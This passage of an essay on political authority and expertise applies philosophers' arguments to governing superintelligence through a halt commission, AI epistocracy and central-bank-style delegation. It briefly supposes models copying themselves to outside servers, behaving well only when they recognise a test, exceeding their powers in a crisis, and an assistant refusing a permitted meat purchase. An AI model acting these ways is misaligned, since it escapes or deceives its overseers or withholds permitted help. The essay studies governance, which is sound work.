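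People sometimes benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that the person is one. Children obey their parents just for being their parents, and on the whole this serves them well. The world could likewise obey the commission out of habit. Viehoff doubts that such arrangements last in politics. Office brings money and respect, so people who lack the knowledge will seek office too. Those who obey from habit won't notice as experts become rarer among the officials, and the officials have little reason to tell them. The state can step in with parents, but nobody has that role over a commission that no government can dismiss.

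Viehoff is more willing to grant authority to technical experts. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and the only doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation but can tell somebody else how to do it. That person ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. The doctor doesn't need special insight into whether the patient's life is worth saving, since the helper already has a duty to save it. Similarly, if citizens have voted to limit the spread of a disease, a government's chief scientist may have authority over how they do it. But this authority is conditional, and it covers only the means to an aim that people already have. Laws are usually meant to settle what people must do, all things considered, so Viehoff doesn't regard such cases as central examples of political authority. They may still be the best model for an AI safety agency.

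### Brennan's reversal

Brennan agrees that the expert/boss fallacy is a fallacy. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he points out that a nutritionist has no right to force anyone to follow a diet, even if it would do them good. But he thinks Estlund has made epistocrats defend more than they need to. They only have to show that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. Brennan calls this the anti-authority tenet.

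The argument rests on Brennan's competence principle, which extends his argument about juries to any incompetent or morally unreasonable decision that takes away people's life, liberty or property by force, or significantly changes their prospects. The principle applies to each decision separately. If a jury was careful in 99 trials but slept through the hundredth, it would be wrong to enforce its last verdict, even if that verdict is correct. Brennan compares such a jury to a doctor who asks a witchdoctor what to prescribe for bronchitis. The witchdoctor throws alphabet soup and reads the name of a drug in the letters. Even if it is the right drug, the doctor has exposed the patient to undue risk.

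Brennan's reasoning about voters seems to apply even better to AI companies. A company that trains a system it may be unable to control is making an extremely risky decision for people who can't opt out. His principle doesn't strictly cover the company, because it doesn't threaten people with force as a government does, but the objection to undue risk still applies. The larger the risk, the more competence the decision should require, as *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues for voting. The standard for superintelligence would be so high that perhaps no company, parliament or commission could meet it.

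That possibility shows the limit of the argument. Brennan himself says that competence is necessary but not sufficient for holding power, and that his principle leaves open whether there should be any bosses. The principle can disqualify unsuitable people without giving anyone else a right to rule. A defender of the commission can use it to show that companies should not decide alone, and perhaps that an uninformed referendum should not decide either, but needs a further argument for why the commission should decide instead.

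Brennan also accepts, for the sake of argument, that epistocracy fails Estlund's acceptability requirement, but he replies that this would be a small injustice, about as bad as a minimum voting age and less bad than incompetent rule. A bright 17-year-old may reasonably object to being kept from voting, but will soon be 18, and under Brennan's scheme almost anyone could qualify by studying for the exam. People under the commission can't expect to join it by growing older or passing a test. Brennan would also try his system first in one small place, perhaps New Hampshire, because nobody knows how well it would work, but a worldwide halt can't be tried in one place first.

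### Stopping a dangerous training run

Suppose the commission's inspectors find a company training a model that has begun to copy itself to outside servers, and the staff can't stop it. Almost all of these arguments support the inspectors if they want to cut the power. The company's directors would follow their own moral reasons better by obeying, which is what Raz requires. Everyone wants to stay alive, so the inspectors are in much the same position as the doctor on the plane. Brennan's objection to undue risk counts against the company. The inspectors' reason also meets Estlund's requirement, because it is that people may stop others from killing them, and a view that rejected this would hardly be reasonable.

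The inspectors would be permitted to cut the power even if they had no authority. People may use force to prevent serious harm to others when there is good evidence of the danger, milder measures would not work, and the force is in proportion to the threat. This is why a bystander may take the keys from a drunk lorry driver. Expertise matters because it makes the evidence good, but anyone who knew the same facts, such as an electrician on the night shift, would also be permitted to cut the power.

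Permission to prevent harm differs from authority most clearly when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the copying was a harmless fault in the logging software. If the commission had authority, the company may still have had a duty to shut down when told to. If the inspectors were only preventing harm, the company had no such duty, and the inspectors have damaged an innocent firm. They probably owe it compensation, even if they acted reasonably on the evidence.

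A danger can justify force without being certain. Most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone, but others may still take their keys. The less likely the danger is, though, the less force it can justify. Justifying a weekend power cut takes much less evidence than justifying the military strikes that MIRI's draft treaty allows.

### Keeping a halt for decades

A long halt binds many people who threaten nobody. Under MIRI's draft, a university that keeps 17 H100 chips in a basement without monitoring breaks the rules, and so may a lecturer who teaches a banned method for making training more efficient. Neither is about to cause a catastrophe, and their actions matter only because of what other people might do with the same chips or method. The permission to prevent harm therefore gives only weak grounds, if any, for stopping them. Yet a halt works only if people follow its rules even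 when their own conduct is harmless. Similarly, the legal blood alcohol limit applies even to the rare driver who can drive safely above it, and that driver's duty to obey comes from the law rather than from any danger.

A halt that lasts for decades therefore needs authority, and expertise is a poor source of it. The need to coordinate everyone's conduct is a better source, but then the commission's power comes from the treaty, and it matters who agreed to the treaty. Viehoff also warns about rules for filling an office meant to last decades or longer, because the qualities it needs may change. A commission chosen in 2027 for its understanding of neural networks might by 2050 spend most of its time on smuggled chips, rationed medicines and governments that want to leave the treaty.

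Raz's conditions also become harder to meet over time. A woman of 70 with heart disease may have little to gain herself from a halt that continues after her death. She still has a moral reason not to put others in danger, so the commission may have authority over her, but only if it gives proper weight to what she loses because of the halt, and keeps doing so for as long as the halt applies to her.

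Brennan's principle restricts the commission. Each year the halt continues, it changes people's prospects by force, so someone must competently decide to continue it. But the imaginary treaty keeps the ban in place whenever the commission fails to respond. A halt that continued because the members hadn't met, or hadn't read the new evidence, would be as unjust on Brennan's account as a conviction by a jury that wasn't listening. The permission to prevent harm needs fresh evidence for the same reason. Health officials may confine someone with an infectious disease, but not for 20 years without retesting them.

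### Deciding what superintelligence is for

Suppose the halt then ends and the commission also decides what goals the first superintelligence will pursue. It might choose the greatest total happiness, the survival of existing cultures, or obedience to elected governments. Its choice would shape everyone's life, perhaps permanently, because the values of a sufficiently powerful AI system could constrain people as tightly as any law.

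The commission can no longer act like the doctor on the plane, because its task is to choose the aim. That would require moral expertise, and people with different values can't agree on who has it. Estlund's remarks about Catholics apply here almost word for word. If a goal comes from one view of what makes life good, someone who reasonably holds another view is subjected to a doctrine they don't share, even if it is true. Brennan's principle might disqualify a company that picked the goal to please its shareholders, but it might also disqualify the commission, because nobody has shown competence at choosing a purpose for all of humanity.

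Raz's second condition seems to count against the commission too, since people should make some choices for themselves, such as whom to marry, even if somebody else would choose better. The comparison with marriage is imperfect, because nobody can choose a purpose for superintelligence by themselves, and one vote among eight billion isn't much self-determination. Raz's idea of autonomy suggests a better argument. He thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives through the projects and relationships they take up. Some of the reasons the commission would have to weigh therefore don't exist yet, because they depend on choices people haven't made.

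The defender's best remaining argument is that choosing a superintelligence's goals is itself a way to prevent harm. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everybody, so those who may stop a dangerous training run may surely also make sure that the goals are safe. This argument would let the commission forbid goals that are likely to cause a catastrophe, such as one country's conquest of another, but the permission to prevent harm allows no more interference than the danger requires. If both the survival of existing cultures and obedience to elected governments would be safe goals, the danger gives the commission no reason to impose one rather than the other. If only one goal was safe, the commission might be permitted to impose it on any system that somebody was about to switch on, but it would have at least as strong a case for keeping the system off until people had agreed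 on what they wanted from it.

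## What rule by a perfectly reliable expert or AI would still lack

People might never agree on what they want from a superintelligence, and some would rather let it decide. Suppose the commission ends its halt with a handover like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The commission switches on an aligned superintelligence, gives it the final decision on every public question, and disbands.

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue (2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any human or group of humans. He argues that AI epistocracy avoids the most popular objections to epistocracy but would still deny a people something important.

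### Objections that a superintelligence would escape

Many of the usual objections to expert rule don't apply to a perfectly reliable AI. Aristotle and Landemore warned that a wise few may judge worse than a larger group that includes them, but an AI epistocrat, by definition, judges better than all of humanity working together. Dahl's complaint that specialists are amateurs outside their own fields fails for the same reason. An aligned AI would also have no shares or salary to protect.

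The demographic objection becomes much weaker too. The AI's accuracy already reflects any hidden bias it picked up in training, and it is still more accurate than every human alternative. No class of people would gain votes at another's expense, since nobody's vote would decide anything. The people who trained the AI might have had far more influence on its values than everyone else, but that objection concerns how it came to power.

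Doubts about who counts as an expert are harder to remove. Donahue's definition requires the AI to be more reliable, but people may not be able to tell that it is. If a reasonable person could still doubt it, Estlund's acceptability requirement would block the AI's rule, even if the doubt were mistaken. Inferring a right to rule from expertise alone would also still commit the expert/boss fallacy, even if the expertise were superhuman.

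Lippert-Rasmussen's point about half-hearted inspections also applies even to a perfectly reliable AI. The AI would correctly predict that people work harder under laws they have made themselves, but it could get that effort only by returning the decision to them.

### Achieving something together

Donahue's Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Under AI rule, individuals could still be brave or generous, but they could not decide together to make their country more just. He thinks this would hold however good technology became at identifying correct decisions.

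The British campaign against the slave trade may be an example of what he means. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions in 1792, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. If a superintelligence had abolished the trade by decree, just as many Africans would have been spared, but abolition would not have been the British public's achievement. Private action could not have replaced the law either, since the trade continued even though many families boycotted slave-grown sugar.

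The example also poses a problem for Donahue. If a superintelligence could have stopped the slave trade in 1700, it would have been monstrous to keep it switched off so that the British could improve their moral record a century later. The enslaved people on the ships had no reason to care who got the credit for ending it. An opportunity to stop doing wrong is valuable partly because wrong is being done, usually to someone else.

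Donahue can reply that he asks only for adequate opportunity. An AI could prevent atrocities and leave people to decide how to treat prisoners, refugees or animals. This reply makes his objection much more plausible but weaker against limited epistocracy, because a commission that controlled only the halt would leave almost every other moral question to the public. The objection is stronger against a commission that also chose the goals of the first superintelligence, because that choice could settle most other moral questions.

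If collective achievement matters as much as Donahue thinks, an AI that decides correctly would presumably know this and leave some decisions to people. It might even choose these decisions better than the drafters of a constitution would. How much people could achieve would depend on how often the AI stepped in. A child who bakes a cake while a parent watches the oven has achieved something, but less than if the cake could have burned.

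### Survival against self-government

Survival seems to come first, since an extinct people achieves nothing more. Still, the answer depends on how much safer AI rule would be and how long it would last. Let s be the chance that humanity survives if it governs itself, and s + g the chance if the AI governs. Suppose that losing the opportunity for collective achievement removes a share d of the value of every year under AI rule. If the AI would rule for as long as people existed, and had no other advantages, its rule would be better when

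(s + g) × (1 − d) > s

The length of the future doesn't appear in this formula. A longer future makes survival more valuable, but it also makes the loss of self-government last longer. (The figures below are invented.)

| Survival if people govern themselves | Survival under AI rule | AI rule is better if d is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | about 49% |
| 90% | 99% | about 9% |
| 98% | 99% | about 1% |

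Someone who thought d was 20% would accept permanent AI rule in a desperate situation but not in a fairly safe one. Other benefits, such as cures for diseases, would strengthen the case for AI rule. Temporary rule is much easier to justify, because 30 years without self-government would be a small loss in a future of thousands of years. A defender of permanent AI rule therefore has to show that the danger is also permanent, or that people could never safely take power back.

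### Choosing the ruler

Citizens might achieve something by choosing a superintelligence to rule them. If they argued for years about whether to trust it, tested it, and voted to accept its rule, they would have made a hard moral decision together. They would also deserve some credit for its later decisions, as voters do when a government they elected passes a good law.

But most of that credit would belong to the generation that voted. People born 200 years later would have inherited their ruler, and one inherited decision is hardly a record of achievement. Regular votes on whether to keep the AI would help only if people could still govern themselves after voting no, and they might not know how after two centuries without practice.

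Citizens who voted against rule by the AI would have a different complaint. In a paper on paternalism, Estlund considers an individual right against "asymmetrical subjection", roughly a right not to live under others' legal power without having equal power in return. If each person has such a right, a majority can't give it up for everyone else.

Estlund also sees a difficulty in the "competence gap" that allows adults to override children's choices, because a large enough gap between adults might justify epistocracy in the same way. The gap between a superintelligence and an adult could be wider than the gap between an adult and a child. But parents may overrule children because children would make serious mistakes, not merely because parents are cleverer. A competent adult doesn't lose any rights because someone else is far more intelligent. On this view, a superintelligence could justifiably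 overrule people only where they were likely to go badly wrong without it. That might include controlling other superintelligences, but not setting school holidays.

### Deference and visible equality

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to rule by experts because it asks citizens to obey blindly. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* criticises several ways of avoiding the slow work of public argument. As *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains, she thinks these shortcuts all require blind deference, whether to majorities, experts or people chosen by lot. She also thinks political results improve only when citizens form a collective will by persuading each other.

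*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* replies that deference to technical experts isn't blind, because people can justify it by saying that experts know more. By that standard, obeying a perfectly reliable AI wouldn't be blind either. But Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes political blind deference from the reflective and informational kinds. Roughly, people defer blindly in the political sense when they must obey decisions they cannot shape or contest. Good evidence that the AI is reliable would give people a reason to believe it without giving them any control over its decisions.

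The AI might try to meet Lafont's objection by explaining every law to every citizen and answering their questions. Citizens would still have no control over a law unless they could reject it after hearing the explanation, and in that case the AI would only be an adviser. A superhuman persuader might also convince almost anyone of almost anything, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the AI's reasons were good.

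An AI could instead try to find out what people want and do that. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a supercomputer called Multivac interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss the story in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* and argue that a people has no collective will independent of the procedure for finding it. They see polls, elections and AI summaries as reasonable but fallible pictures of that will. They recommend using AI summaries to help people think and find common ground, but warn against making them binding. If they are right, even a perfect AI could not discover what the public wants before the public has worked it out. This matters much more for choosing what superintelligence is for than for judging whether a training run is dangerous.

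Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, has doubts about Lafont's position. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, his commentary on her book, points out that people disagree in good faith about nearly everything except very abstract principles, and that citizens often know little about politics because modern societies divide up work. Citizens of real democracies therefore defer to others a great deal. Comparing AI rule with rule by a public that has talked everything through makes democracy look better than it is.

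Christiano requires public equality, meaning that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Equal votes do this simply, because everyone can see that nobody's vote counts twice. AI rule would not show citizens that the ruler gave their interests any weight, so it would fail this requirement even though all citizens would equally have no vote.

Suppose the AI sends a scarce vaccine to one town and none to the next, because it has correctly predicted where an outbreak will start. It has treated both towns fairly, but people in the second can't tell this from favouritism. Published figures on health and income would help, and after a few years people there might see that they had done just as well as the first town. For goods that are harder to measure, such as respect for a minority's way of life, people might never find out whether they were treated fairly.

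### Rost's six conditions

This difficulty is central to the work of Tony Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost 2026) argues that political theory has always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in broadly the same way. The paper examines what happens to ordinary standards of good government without that assumption.

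Rost imagines something milder than Donahue's AI epistocracy. A superintelligence that is at least trying to do its job has authority over one specified field, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, must regularly renew its mandate, and can suspend or dissolve it. This is close to replacing the commission's members with a superintelligence, but the safeguards are better than the commission's.

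Rost then applies six conditions, testing each on an existing institution first.

| Condition | What it requires | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Sentencing software | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | New political theory |
| Accountability | The ruler is open, answers questions and faces penalties | Central banks | All three checks weaken together | Technical progress |
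| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Nobody has shown how to guarantee this | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | It could interfere at will, even if it never did | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' warnings about EU laws | Its field keeps expanding | Better institutional design |
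| Resilience | Its failures stay contained | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutional design |

Rost finds structural failures on four of the six: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. A structural failure comes from the gap in ability itself, so it would occur however engineers built the system.

The sentencing example shows why legitimacy is hard to achieve. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they received warnings and the program did not determine the sentence. Its developer kept its workings secret, a problem that publishing them would have solved. But people might have full access to a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand it.

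Legislators can hold even a secretive central bank to account by questioning its governor and appointing someone else. Each check can make up for weaknesses in another because legislators, with help from economists, can judge the bank's performance. If overseers can't judge a superintelligence's performance, they can't understand its disclosures, test its answers or know when to penalise it. Rost finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the ability to judge performance, so they would fail together without it.

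The limits on the AI's field would also come under pressure. Legislatures might give it more work because it did the first job well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and succeed so well that everyone approved afterwards. Few subjects have clear boundaries, so an AI that began by checking computer chips could soon have good reasons to regulate energy and trade. Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, but other Romans could have acted against him if he had stayed.

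Rost's worry about depending on one system is persuasive only for some decisions. Suppose that ten governments each decide correctly 80% of the time, independently, while an AI deciding for all ten is right 95% of the time. The AI is much better on average, but 5% of the time all ten countries are wrong together. If the governments decided separately, that would happen only about once in ten million decisions. This favours ten governments if the countries that avoid a mistake can help the others recover. But if a mistake by any one country would be fatal for all of them, as it might be with superintelligence, the AI is far safer, because all ten governments would be right only about 11% of the time.

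Rost considers the objection that the six conditions come from democratic and republican theory, so a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results, with central banks, for example, largely meeting the accountability condition. That shows the conditions can distinguish between institutions, but not that a ruler needs to meet them all. Rost rules out any proposal that fails even one condition, while admitting that actual institutions don't meet all six perfectly. It would be fairer to ask whether the AI falls further short of the conditions than the alternatives do.

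There are also ways to check a decision without understanding it. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read. If people could check some of a superintelligence's decisions similarly, the gap in ability would matter less for those decisions, though no program can verify that a law is fair.

### Whether taking part matters apart from results

Instrumentalists reject most of these objections because they regard political institutions as tools and think a right to take part matters only for the results it produces. Brennan has compared democracy to a hammer, which people should replace if they find a better one.

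*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides complaints about expert-led alignment into two kinds. Instrumental complaints are about its consequences, such as that it would increase inequality or fail to serve the public good. Non-instrumental complaints, such as that it would impose values on people or dominate them, apply whatever the consequences. A perfectly reliable AI would resolve all the instrumental complaints, so anyone who still opposed rule by it would have to show that the non-instrumental ones matter in their own right.

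The instrumentalist can point out that most people have very little power to lose, since a single vote rarely matters. A reader's comment on a Forethought newsletter post makes a similar point and adds that people might have more freedom and agency under a benevolent emperor than they do today. If two countries had the same laws, freedoms, health and wealth, but an AI had written the laws in one of them, it would be hard to say exactly what that country's citizens were missing.

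Opponents of instrumentalism can answer with the example of a trial. Suppose a machine could tell with certainty whether a defendant was guilty. Many people would still want the defendant to have a chance to speak before the sentence. An instrumentalist will say that this preference is a habit from a world where hearings prevent mistakes. Nobody has ever lived under an infallible judge, so that explanation is hard to rule out, and strong feelings about infallible rulers are therefore rather poor evidence for either side.

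Rost calls the instrumentalist defence the strongest case for AI governance but thinks it leads to a regress. To know whether the AI is producing good results, people need measures of success that don't depend on it. Somebody must then judge whether those measures capture what people value, and the AI may be the only one able to do so. The AI could also influence the figures people use to judge it.

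This doesn't refute instrumentalism about an AI that really is perfectly reliable. But people would have to decide whether to give up power before they could be sure they had one. Suppose there were a 5% chance that its values were subtly wrong. If people kept the power to remove it, they might sometimes overrule it when it was right, but they would have some chance of correcting a disaster. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep human control, at least until people can check that such an AI is reliable without relying on its word.

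## Ways to divide decisions between experts and the public

Humans can keep control over advanced AI without everyone voting on every decision. Few voters could tell a safe training run from a dangerous one, so any sensible arrangement leaves many decisions to experts. But governments could divide the hypothetical commission's work between its members and the public, and central banks are the usual model for this.

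### What central banks do

The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The Treasury must define "price stability" at least once a year, in a notice that it publishes and puts before Parliament. Since 2003 the target has been 2% inflation. A committee of nine then sets interest rates to meet the target. Britain's finance minister appoints four of its members and must be satisfied that they have relevant knowledge or experience. The Bank publishes each member's vote, so anyone can later compare their judgements with what happened.

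Elected politicians can overrule the committee, but only openly and for a short time. In "extreme economic circumstances", the Treasury may give the Bank orders on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest requires them. An order lapses after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. Parliament can also change the Act. No government can overrule the commission in this way.

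Politicians could listen to economists and then set interest rates themselves, so the committee's expertise doesn't explain why it decides instead of advising. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, makes this point in *Unelected Power*, summarised in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. Tucker thinks delegation makes sense only where politicians can't credibly commit to a policy. A government that promises low inflation may still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Businesses that expect this will raise their prices early, so the promise fails even if the government meant to keep it.

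Central bank independence seems to improve results. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque studied 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. After governments gave central banks more legal independence, the money supply grew more slowly relative to the economy, and inflation stayed closer to official targets. To test whether the reforms caused these changes, they looked at reforms that countries made under their neighbours' influence. The effect is modest. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports an estimate that an average reform raises a bank's credibility, measured by how closely inflation matches its target, by 6% after ten years.

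Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, looked at 132 changes of governor in 28 economies. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons. This may partly be because governments in economic trouble are more likely to make such appointments.

The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, however, finds that legal independence predicts price stability poorly and recommends that governments concentrate on transparency and accountability. The two findings may be compatible, because Jung and his co-authors found significant effects in democracies but not in autocracies, and independence may work best where somebody monitors the central bank.

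Governments can also take the power back. Jung and colleagues counted 76 countries that had at some point reduced their central bank's legal independence, 15 of them by a lot. They also cite research showing that about 10% of central banks faced political pressure in an average year of the 2010s. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* finds that legal independence weakens when populism rises within a country. Leaders would probably be more tempted to capture an AI commission, since the one who did could decide who gets superintelligence first.

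### Whether AI safety has a measurable goal

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way statisticians measure inflation every month, so bank supervision is a closer comparison than monetary policy. Bank supervisors also try to prevent rare disasters. In *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) examined reforms in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019 and found that banks had fewer bad loans where supervisors had become more independent. *The Measure of Financial Regulators' Independence*, in Addis Fortune, reports no sign that tougher supervision made banks less efficient or profitable.

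Bad loans are only a proxy for financial crises, which are what supervisors want to prevent. Money and Banking points out that American law doesn't quantify this goal, and that much of the relevant information is confidential. Tucker suggests that legislators state how often they would tolerate a crisis as bad as the one in 2008.

Legislators could do something similar for AI by setting a limit of, say, one chance in 10,000 of catastrophe each year. But they would struggle to tell whether the commission was keeping to it. If the true risk were one in 100, a hundred times the limit, there would still be a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.9% if the commission had kept to the limit. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that it had, whereas a central bank that misses its target by even a factor of two is in trouble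 within months.

Some goals are easier to measure, such as how often models break out of test environments or how many dangerous actions monitors catch. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes inspectors modelled on bank supervisors, with access to the evidence that a company's safety team relies on, including records of a model's written reasoning. This would improve on judging companies from outside. But a developer who knows the measurements can train a model to do well on them, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

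Tucker sets seven conditions for giving power to an independent agency. The table applies them to interest rates and to two jobs the commission might do. (The ratings for AI are rough judgements, not Tucker's.)

| Condition | Setting interest rates | Policing a computing limit | Deciding when a halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes | Yes, as a number of operations | Not in a form anyone can check |
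| The public's preferences are stable and concern a serious harm | Mostly | Probably | Doubtful if the halt lasts for decades |
| Politicians can't credibly commit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can assess them | Largely | Largely, if inspectors can find the chips | No one has tested them on superintelligence |
| The agency makes no big choices about values or who gains and loses | Mostly | Mostly | No |
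| Legislators can monitor the agency | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Officials care about their reputation for meeting the goal | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, but nobody may ever learn if they were right |

AI meets the commitment condition very well. Any government would be tempted to relax a computing limit to overtake a rival, and each would accept the limit more readily if it knew that others couldn't easily relax theirs. This is a good reason to let an independent agency police the limit, but a weaker reason to let it decide when the whole halt ends, because that decision fails most of the other conditions.

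### Elected representatives as experts

Legislators who supervised the commission would need some knowledge of their own. Landa and Pevnick argue in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that a well-designed election system produces knowledgeable representatives. These representatives rule over everybody else between elections, so representative democracy is already a kind of epistocracy. Landa and Pevnick think it avoids the usual objections to epistocracy, for two reasons.

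One argument for leaving decisions to elected representatives is that holding office can make an ordinary person decide better. A vote in a parliament of 400 is far more likely to change the result than a vote in an electorate of 40 million, so a representative has more reason to study the question. Representatives who want to keep their seats also have a reason to care how their decisions turn out for voters. Both incentives are necessary, because power without elections would mainly increase the temptation to abuse it. Landa and Pevnick note that people chosen by lot would have the power but would not have to seek re-election.

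The other reason is that voters can compare politicians and keep the better ones. This deals with the difficulty of identifying experts, because nobody has to agree in advance on who is wise. If the winners share a hidden bias, voters who see the bad results can keep replacing them until the results improve. Landa and Pevnick admit that real elections often reward ambition and wealth instead, and they defend only well-designed systems.

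Voters have the easier job in this arrangement because they can notice that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it. They also don't need to pay much attention if a free press could expose a politician's failures at any time, because the politician will usually behave as though somebody is watching.

This works much less well for a halt on superintelligence. If the halt succeeds, voters see no disaster, but they still notice missing medicines and slower growth. A politician who ended the halt would get credit for the benefits straight away, and if ending it turned out to be a mistake, there might be no later election in which voters could punish it. No electorate chooses a government for the whole world, so a national legislature could supervise the commission only on behalf of its own citizens.

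Landa and Pevnick also criticise the central bank model, in which citizens choose the ends and experts choose the means. Suppose voters tell their representatives to reduce racial differences in wealth as far as possible. If the gap narrows a little, voters can't tell whether this was the best anyone could do or whether the representatives quietly pursued another goal. People also disagree about what counts as a means. A legislature told to minimise the loss of innocent life might ban both handguns and abortion, and many citizens would object that it had treated their rights as mere means.

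The commission could easily make the same mistake. If its only goal were to minimise the risk of catastrophe, it would have a reason to ban teaching and publishing research. MIRI's draft treaty does this in part, although many people value free inquiry for its own sake. A public mandate would therefore need to list what the commission may not do as well as what it should achieve. Landa and Pevnick add that a body concerned with only one issue can't judge what society should give up in other areas. An AI commission would face this problem with medicine, energy and defence.

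### Scientific consensus and public support

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published a statement that gives both experts and the public a say in whether superintelligence is developed (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on development, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and if there is "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the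 launch.

The two conditions fit the two parts of the decision well, since scientists judge whether the danger has fallen and the public judges whether the remaining risk is worth accepting. Both must agree before the prohibition can end. But the statement is only one sentence long and leaves out details an institution would need. It names nobody to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, and it doesn't define the public, which could mean Americans, the citizens of countries with AI companies, or everyone. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so governments could keep the prohibition after both were met.

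The signatories seem to want different things. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which covers only the first condition. The actor Stephen Fry thinks there is no need to build superintelligence at all. They can both support the prohibition now but disagree about when it should end.

The institute also polled Americans. According to Hardin, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or may want only modest changes. The 64% is better evidence, though the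 institute was campaigning for that answer. It suggests that many people would like scientists to have a veto, which is much weaker than wanting them to make the final decision.

### Choosing an AI's values in three steps

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum consider who should choose the rules an AI system follows, and separate this from the technical problem of making the system follow them. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or on a written list of principles known as a constitution. Neither technique determines who chooses the rules, since either philosophers or the public could supply the ratings or write the list.

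For each situation an AI might face, somebody has to identify the relevant reasons, measure their strength, and combine them into a verdict on what the AI may do. Steingrüber and Baum suggest several ways to divide this work between experts and the public. The two groups could handle different situations or different steps. They could also share a step. For example, the public could list the relevant reasons, and experts could then add some or veto others.

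Suppose a woman asks a hospital's AI assistant for her father's diagnosis. Members of the public might list reasons such as the father's privacy, the daughter's worry, and the help she could give him. A lawyer would add the law on confidentiality. Someone must then decide how much privacy matters compared with family ties, and opinions differ a good deal between countries. Finally, someone must turn these weights into a rule and check that it is consistent with the rules for similar cases. Experts are well suited to this last task. If they also did the weighing, they could give privacy so much weight that the public's other reasons hardly mattered. A consultation that only collects reasons therefore gives the public much less power than it seems to.

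Steingrüber and Baum doubt both the expert and the democratic approach. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove which values are correct, so experts can't justify imposing theirs simply by being right. Supporters of democracy hope that a fair procedure can provide the justification instead. But any procedure relies on values, such as the equality of votes, that somebody might reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide an AI. If experts then fill the gaps, they face the original objection to imposing their values.

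Experts might answer that some methods allow for uncertainty about values. One, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores each option under several moral theories and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be true. Suppose experts think there is a 70% chance that eating meat is harmless, in which case helping someone buy it scores +1, and a 30% chance that it is seriously wrong, in which case helping scores −10. (The numbers are invented.) Refusing to help scores zero. The expected score for helping is

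0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

The assistant should therefore refuse, even though the experts think eating meat is probably fine. A customer might reasonably reject the method, the probabilities or the scores, so the disagreement remains, but fewer people will notice it.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce customers who can easily buy it some other way. If governments kept any one AI from becoming unavoidable, people could choose between systems with different values, and a bad choice would be easy to reverse. This is a good solution for shopping assistants, but it wouldn't work for a single superintelligence that made decisions for everyone, because people who disliked its values would have no alternative. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgement and public participation may be best, at least for some uses, but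 they leave open how to combine the two.

### How much power a public process has

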